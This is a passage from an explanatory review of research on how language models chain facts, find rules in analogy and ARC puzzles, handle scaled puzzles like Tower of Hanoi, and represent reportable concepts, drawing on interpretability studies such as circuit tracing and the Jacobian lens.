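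In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small open models questions of two to four hops, and also asked for each fact separately. For 1,029 of the two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, gave both facts correctly when asked separately. It answered 420 of these two-hop questions incorrectly, so its gap was 420/1,029, or 41 per cent. The same calculation gives the other gaps in the table.

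| Model | Hops | Right | Wrong, though every fact was known | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 298 | 56% |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 366 | 73% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 178 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 59% |

Missing knowledge cannot explain these figures, because the calculation leaves out every question for which the model got either fact wrong. Including those questions would add failures caused by missing knowledge. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of knowing each fact would know both only 81 per cent of the time, and would fail on many of the rest.

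A model may give the right answer once by luck, which makes it harder to be sure that it knows a fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) adds a check that the model knows each fact reliably. This check removed 15 to 44 per cent of the cases that had passed the usual one, and it lowered models' overall failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge therefore somewhat inflates the measured gap between knowing facts and connecting them.

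Larger models have smaller gaps, but the improvement levels off. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested a range of models on four kinds of two-hop task. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39 per cent in the largest, with 405 billion, but did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, did better. The gap was 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18 per cent for its reasoning model o4-mini, while DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced the gap only from 41 to 31 per cent.

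### Reading the bridge entity

If a network chains two facts, the bridge entity should appear in its activations before the answer does. The simplest way to look for it is the logit lens. A language model normally converts only the top layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a lower layer, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if processing stopped there.

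Yang and colleagues used the lens to define a recall score for the bridge entity e₂ at layer *l*:

recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(xˡ) W)ₑ₂

Here xˡ is the vector at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". LayerNorm rescales it, and the matrix W turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the first token of "Stevie Wonder". If that token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the recall score rises from −6.9 to −4.6.

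The team tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", comparing each with versions that named another song, such as "Thriller". If the first hop, from song to singer, takes place, recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with "Superstition". Recall was higher in up to 71 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 78 per cent for the largest, where chance is 50 per cent.

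To test the second hop, they calculated whether a tiny change to xˡ that increased the recall score would also bring the model's predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in at most 64 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 61 per cent for the largest, again with chance at 50 per cent. Larger models were apparently better at identifying the singer, but no better at using his identity to answer the question. The results also varied widely between kinds of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 kinds gave strong evidence of both hops, while others gave almost none.

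Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer where each hop happens. They used a more flexible method called Patchscopes, in which the model generates a description of one of its own activations. Researchers run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save an activation from the last token of "Imagine". They then run the model on a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder "x", and replace the activation at "x" with the saved one. If the model then writes about John Lennon, they infer that the activation encodes him.

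The method recovered the bridge entity from that position in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly. The answer became readable at about layer 17, at the last token of the prompt. This order is consistent with the network identifying Lennon, passing the result along and then looking up his spouse.

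It also suggests a reason for the failures. Each layer has its own weights and stores its own share of the model's facts. If the lower layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, but the network identifies Lennon only higher up, it has already passed the layers it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching", which means copying an activation from a higher layer into a lower one and letting the network continue from there, so that it can use the lower layers again. This produced the right answer for up to 66 per cent of the questions a model had got wrong despite storing both facts. A question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, but no one selects that pair when a model answers normally, so the figure is an upper limit on what the extra layers could contribute.

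Patchscopes has a weakness similar to a probe with a large hidden layer. The layers that run after the researcher inserts the activation may compute who performed "Imagine" instead of just decoding it from the activation.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic give the most detailed account of a two-hop answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their method, circuit tracing, aims to recover the whole route from the prompt to the answer.

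Circuit tracing begins with a replacement model. The team trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude's layers that process each position separately, using 30 million features of the kind that sparse autoencoders find. For a given prompt, they kept Claude's own attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the imitation was inexact. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew an attribution graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. The team removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand.

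In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. These combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

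They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the later layers must be able to look up the capital of whatever state the features represent. Anthropic made similar swaps in 2026 in the J-space, a small set of representations that a model is ready to put into words.

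The swap does not measure how much the Texas route contributes without intervention, because the shortcut is active too. Some of the team's other swaps, to places that were not US states, needed stronger activation to change the answer. Dallas is also a chosen example, since Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as successes and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

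An intermediate result can also be a number. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9". Other features represent the multiplication still to come, and the network uses the 9 in the next step instead of writing it down.

The team also used circuit tracing on poetry. When they gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, expecting it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed.

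When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The same edits had no effect at other positions. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line. For example, the "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which prepares the comparison. When the team inserted a planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features.

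The rhyme experiments show that Claude can choose a concept that appears nowhere in the text and use it several words later to connect sound with meaning, though the experiments don't involve a chain of facts.

### Facts learned apart

Austin, Dallas and Texas often appear together in text, so Claude had many chances to learn how they are related. A harder test is to teach a model new facts separately and see whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, reports such a test on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The researchers trained the models further on invented facts. No earlier text could contain the combined answer, so the models could get it right only by combining the facts. They failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

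Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on a made-up world of entities and relations, so they controlled every fact in its training data. The network learned each fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training examples.

With enough training, the network answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other chains. Later in training, it also improved on questions whose first fact had only appeared alone. But when the second fact had only appeared alone, the network stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

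The lower layers did not cause the failure, since the network had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. After enough training, the network still gave the right answer when the team replaced the entity's activation at that layer with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. The network had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a single-hop question, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by showing that a simple linear formula could predict the top layer's activation from the one at layer 5. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do a second lookup, starting from the bridge entity. They can learn to do this for facts that appear second in training chains, but they get no training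 in looking up facts that appear only on their own.

This may also explain the mixed results with invented facts. Ordinary text probably uses a real fact in many combinations, whereas the models had only just learned the invented ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy similar to back-patching. They made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the activations through the network a second time. This let the second lookup use the same weights as the first, and the network succeeded on all four combinations of facts. Their network is much simpler than a commercial model, but the result shows that a model can store a fact well enough to recite it without being able to combine it with other facts.

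### Whether the hops happen in order

Biran and Zhang both describe the network finding the bridge entity at a lower layer and the answer at a higher one. Liu and colleagues dispute that networks generally work this way. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable.

For two-hop questions, the order was as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 5 on average, and the answer at about layer 10. For four-hop questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity, which appeared between layers 5 and 6. The team calls this layer-order inversion. A strict chain could not produce it, because each step would need the result of the previous one.

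They propose instead that the network recalls many loosely relevant facts at once in its lower layers, and that the wording of the question makes some more likely than others. Attention in the higher layers then selects an answer. The early trace of the answer works like a hunch. To test whether it matters, they disrupted activations at different positions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disrupting the lower layers at the end of the question had a larger effect than disrupting them at the subject's name. In Llama 3 8B, it had a much smaller effect, so the better model seems to depend less on hunches.

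An answer that is readable early may also be just a good guess. If a four-hop question ends by asking for a continent, a guess will often be right. Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy readings and still found the inversion at four hops, but their method, like Biran's, lets the network process the activation further while describing it. Their evidence counts against a fixed order of steps in long chains, but not against the two-hop account, since they found no inversion at two hops.

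### How far models get now

In October, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of up to six hops in *ImplicitHop*, with reasoning turned off. They built the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For questions answered from memory, they first checked that the model had learned every fact. They also discarded chains with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct Wikidata link between two entities that were not neighbours in the chain.

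The models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, a compositionality gap of 36 to 63 per cent. They got at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops right. Although these models are much more capable than those of 2024, their gaps range from just below to well above the 39 per cent that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in the largest Llama 3 model. That study used different questions, however.

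The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. At six hops, Kimi answered 29 per cent correctly, while the other two were at chance. Biran's account would predict some advantage, because attention can bring in a fact from the prompt at any layer, while a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it.

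Models sometimes fail to connect facts even when the prompt contains them. The same team listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked models for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models almost always named a direct neighbour correctly, but they named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. A random choice would be right about 14 per cent of the time in networks this sparse. The task is harder than following a single chain because each point has several neighbours and the model must rule out points that are also direct neighbours of the starting point.

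Smaller models can fail on easier tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those others. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Newly trained models with 8 billion weights reached about 50 per cent at best, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. *Composition Collapse* reports failures in 89 per cent of cases on questions about time, even when the model had the facts in its prompt and answered the sub-questions correctly. Success on one kind of chain is therefore poor evidence that a model can chain facts in general.

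### Right answers without a chain

A model can also get a two-hop question right without connecting the two facts. Yoko Ono's name often appears near the title "Imagine", so a model could associate the two without retrieving John Lennon. Biran and colleagues screened for this by deleting part of each question. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question for that model. This removed from about 8,000 to nearly 12,000 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

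The screen catches only associations strong enough to work with part of the question missing. Checking that a model knows both facts isn't enough either, because it may still answer from association. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the bridge entity inside Llama 3 3B, on questions that the model had answered correctly and for which it knew every fact. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director.

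The logit lens can miss an entity that the network represents in some other form. But Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a version of Patchscopes, and their interventions also supported the difference. They found that the model tended to skip the bridge entity when they could get close to the answer by adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input. The model may therefore link some films almost directly to their directors' birth years, much as the shortcut in Claude links Dallas to Austin.

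Across the tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge entity was present. Llama 3 3B apparently connects two concepts when it translates a word's opposite into Spanish but usually does not when it gives a date for a director, though its correct answers look the same in both cases.

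## Applying analogies and rules to new cases

A two-hop question names the relations a model has to combine, but in an analogy the solver has to find the relation first. If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "pqrs" change to? Most people answer "pqrt". They notice that the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet and apply the same change to a string that shares no letters with the first.

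A model that answers "pqrt" to a letter puzzle may have found the rule behind it, or it may just know the alphabet very well. Melanie Mitchell describes a test of this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. A 2023 study had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the letter puzzles using invented alphabets, which they spelled out for the solver. Some had a few letters in the wrong order, and others used symbols such as % and & in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but researchers can still use the method of keeping a problem's structure and changing everything else.

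### Clever Hans and six principles

Clever Hans was a horse who answered questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official German study concluded that his abilities were genuine. He could perform without his trainer present, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He was watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression as his taps reached the right number. Pfungst found that he made this change himself even when he tried not to.

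To find out whether Hans was adding or reading faces, Pfungst had to create situations in which only a horse that could add would succeed. Setting more sums would not have helped, because reading faces gave the right answer every time. Mitchell describes a similar modern case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could also answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

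Mitchell proposes six principles for assessing machine cognition, which she takes largely from research on babies and animals:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. What looks like a smile on a monkey can be a sign of terror.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
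3. Create new variations of the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanisms behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. A student may memorise a solution without understanding it, or understand it and freeze in the exam.
6. Analyse failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important, and it can take years. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, which it did only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The first team's leader then criticized the second team's puppet show. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference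 for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI researchers far too rarely challenge each other's results in this way.

### The right grid from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute applied several of these principles to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After the 2024 ARC contest, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent, which many people took as a sign of abstract reasoning.

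In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as draw the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported a large gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and people on the same kind of puzzle. By 2025 the gap had closed, at least when the models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

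The team sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules capture the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fit all the examples but miss that concept, and incorrect rules don't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. The digits were arbitrary labels, so this rule fit the examples only by coincidence, and it gave the wrong grid for the new case. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude instead chose the second smallest of the rarest digits, which still gave the right grid.

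| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns show how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct grid. The models could run Python code. The figures for people exclude the 19 per cent of correct grids whose rule the team could not classify. o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that did not capture the intended idea.

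An unintended rule can be reasonable, since it fits every example the solver has seen, but many of these rules were shortcuts that failed on the new grid. Combining the team's figures for right and wrong grids shows that o3 drew the right grid about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55 per cent of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same.

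The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures while the models were given rows of digits. People given digits might also start sorting by digit, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning whether high scores show humanlike abstraction, and the models got those scores on digits. They also ran a small test on GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with ten symbols. Its accuracy fell from about 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, and from about 23 to 15 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels should do equally well with either set, though unusual symbols may also be harder for a model to read.

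The rule a model states may not be the one it used. The team checked whether the stated rules matched the grids the models drew, whether or not those grids were correct, and found that they did in over 90 per cent of the cases examined. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models produced the grids, but a model could also produce a grid in some other way and then state a rule that describes it.

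When the models received pictures instead of digits, accuracy understated what they could do. o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but drew only 29 per cent of the grids correctly. Models often got the size of the grid wrong, an error that has little to do with abstraction.

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Each has three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few, and the team checked by hand that the examples determine the rule. They tested only models with public weights, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

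These two figures suggest that the model often has a rule that works for some grids and not for others. But it must have a reliable rule for some puzzles. It got 63 per cent of all the grids right, and if it had an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the model's activations just after it had read the examples. In the middle layers, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar activations. A puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of a puzzle with a different one 73 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). This hardly changed when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent the kind of change a puzzle requires, even when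 the scenes differ. The team has not yet altered these activations, so the evidence meets only the information condition for a representation.

### From memorised sums to a rule

In small networks, researchers have watched a general rule replace memorised answers. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. The networks soon learned every entry they were shown but did no better than chance on the missing ones, so they had only memorised the table. After much more training, their accuracy on the missing entries rose to nearly perfect, a delayed improvement the team named "grokking".

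In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. Their network did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. The network did the equivalent on a 113-hour clock, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and it trained on 30 per cent of them.

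The network turned each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 at 210. Together they make 480. Taking off a full turn of 360 leaves 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. The network did this using the sine and cosine of each angle and a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 9 and 7, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The cosine of 240 degrees is also −0.5, so the matching formula for the sine is needed to distinguish the two angles.

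The network then scored every possible answer by how closely its angle matched the result. On a 113-hour clock, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer one hour off would score almost as well as the right one. The network solved this by using several clocks running at different speeds, since only the right answer scores highly on all of them. To confirm this account, Nanda's team removed the signals for those speeds, which ruined the network's answers. Removing the signals for other speeds did no harm.

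The rule developed gradually inside the network while accuracy on new sums was still poor. That accuracy jumped as the network discarded its memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favours one compact rule over thousands of memorised answers. For most of this period, the network answered the training sums perfectly, so the change could not be seen in those answers.

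People do this kind of sum by adding the two numbers, then subtracting 113 if necessary. The network's rule would count as unintended by the Santa Fe standard, yet it works for every sum. An unfamiliar rule is therefore not always a shortcut, and researchers can check by testing it on a wide range of cases. Nanda's network was tiny and trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums. Its success shows that training to predict answers can produce a general rule, but a large language model is trained on most of its text far fewer times and may learn differently.

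### Larger versions of the same puzzle

If a model has learned the rule for a puzzle, it should be able to solve larger versions. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models could not. They used four puzzles that they could make as large as they liked. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves the puzzle at every size, but the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

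Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. The other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, behaved similarly. On each puzzle, accuracy declined and then fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the length limit. Even putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

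In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment measured whether models could write out long lists of moves rather than whether they could reason. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a list for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit of 64,000. But most models failed before nine disks, when the list still fits easily. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early even when they have room. In another person's replication, one model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

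Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made errors well before they stopped. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move came around move 40 of 255. If a model had only cut its list short, every move it listed would have been correct.

Another possibility is that the models had learned the procedure but made occasional slips. A model that chose the right token 99.9 per cent of the time would complete the eight-disk list, about 2,550 tokens, only 8 per cent of the time. The Apple team tested part of this idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out random sampling as the cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong. The position of the errors is better evidence against occasional slips. If slips were equally likely at every move, the first one should come after about the same number of moves whatever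 the size of the puzzle, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recall the program without working it out. His test shows that the models could state the procedure, but in Apple's test they couldn't reliably carry it out step by step. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative format for the same puzzle. The model writes down the position of the disks after every move, so a researcher can distinguish a badly chosen move from a failure to keep track of the disks.

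Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzle was more damaging. In this puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and their agent have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had included such cases and marked the models as failing. They later dropped these cases and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

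Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, using only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs. With a boat that holds four, it reliably moved 100 pairs in almost 200 crossings, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

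Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was no longer a problem. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Output limits therefore cannot explain the whole collapse, at least in models of that generation.

In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gave no test results and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. His claim is plausible, given that an OpenAI model has since produced a long and original proof. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati agreed that newer models can follow more steps, but he thought most of them had learned from more examples without learning the algorithm. Researchers could test this by rerunning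 the experiments with increasingly large puzzles until the models fail. A gradual decline would suggest occasional slips in a procedure the model knows, while a sudden collapse at some size would favour Kambhampati's explanation.

### Games without instructions

Unlike the Apple puzzles, which stated the rules in the prompt, ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to discover them. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of small, turn-based grid games in March 2026. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to try actions, see what changes, work out the goal and then use that knowledge on further levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a player that wins only after a lot of trial and error scores badly.

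The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

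These scores are better evidence of rule-finding than a high score on the older puzzles, because a player that has never seen a game cannot recall its rules, and the limit on actions leaves few chances to guess. A model that plays as efficiently as a person must be learning something about how the game works and using it to choose its moves.

The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores is harder to interpret, because the model is the same in both. If the adapted setup only removes an obstacle, such as a poor way of keeping earlier moves in view, the lower score understates the model's competence. If the setup suggests how to explore a game, its designers deserve part of the credit for the higher score.

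The score also doesn't show which rule a model has found. A rule about a game can work on every level the designers included, just as Gemini's rule about colour digits fitted every example it had seen. The Santa Fe controls would help here too. Researchers could ask the model to state the rules as it plays, or swap the colours and see whether its score drops. Halfway through a game, they could also change what one action does. A model that had worked out the rules should notice the change within a few moves and adjust only the plans that depend on that action.

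## A shared internal workspace for reporting and reasoning

A game score cannot show which rule a player has found, so it would help to read the concepts a model is using while it works. Earlier experiments did this for one kind of content at a time, such as the discs on a board or the bridge entity in a question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated more generally whether the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models can report are the same ones they reason with, and whether the network treats these concepts differently from everything else it represents.

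### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, and most of their work is unconscious. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace has little room, so contents compete to enter it. Someone can keep their balance while planning a meal because only the planning needs the workspace.

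"Conscious" here means available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. Whether models experience anything is a separate question, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They tested for five properties that the contents of a workspace should have:

1. Verbal report: the model can name the content when asked.
2. Directed modulation: the model can bring the content to mind, or keep it there, on instruction.
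3. Internal reasoning: the content serves as an unspoken step on the way to an answer.
4. Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same content.
5. Selectivity: routine processing goes on without it.

The team searched for representations with the first property and then tested them for the other four. The search method nearly guarantees the first property, so only the tests for the other four are informative.

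### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which researchers had used to look for bridge entities, treats a vector from a lower layer as if it came from the top layer. It becomes unreliable lower down, where the network encodes information differently. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first converts the vector into the top layer's format.

To build the translation, the team ran the model on 1,000 passages of text. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to each entry of an activation would change each entry of the top layer's vector, at the same position and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian. Suppose that raising one entry by 0.01 raises an entry of the final vector by 0.03 in one passage and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Averaging over all the positions and passages gives one matrix for each layer:

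J = E[∂h_final/∂h_layer]

Here E stands for the average. In any single passage, the effect of an activation depends on what the model happens to be doing with it. The average keeps only its general tendency to make the model say certain things, now or later. To read an activation h, the researcher computes

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Multiplying by J translates h into the top layer's format. The remaining steps are the same as in the logit lens, where the matrix W_U scores every token. The output is a ranked list of words that the model is ready to output if the context calls for them.

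The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The team therefore defines the J-space as the activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the mixture of this kind that is closest to it. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

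*A global workspace in language models*, the summary Anthropic published with the paper in July 2026, distinguishes the J-space from a chain of thought because nothing in the J-space has to appear as text. It also notes that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. On a scale where 0 is the bottom of the network and 100 is the top, the J-space's contents become meaningful at about layer 38. From about layer 92, they mostly turn into predictions of the next token.

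The team swaps two concepts in an activation to test whether the model uses what the lens finds. Suppose the activation contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 units of the "ant" vector. The swap changes these to 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Naming a sport and imagining an orange

When the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the team swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Sonnet could also usually report a concept the team had inserted into its activations.

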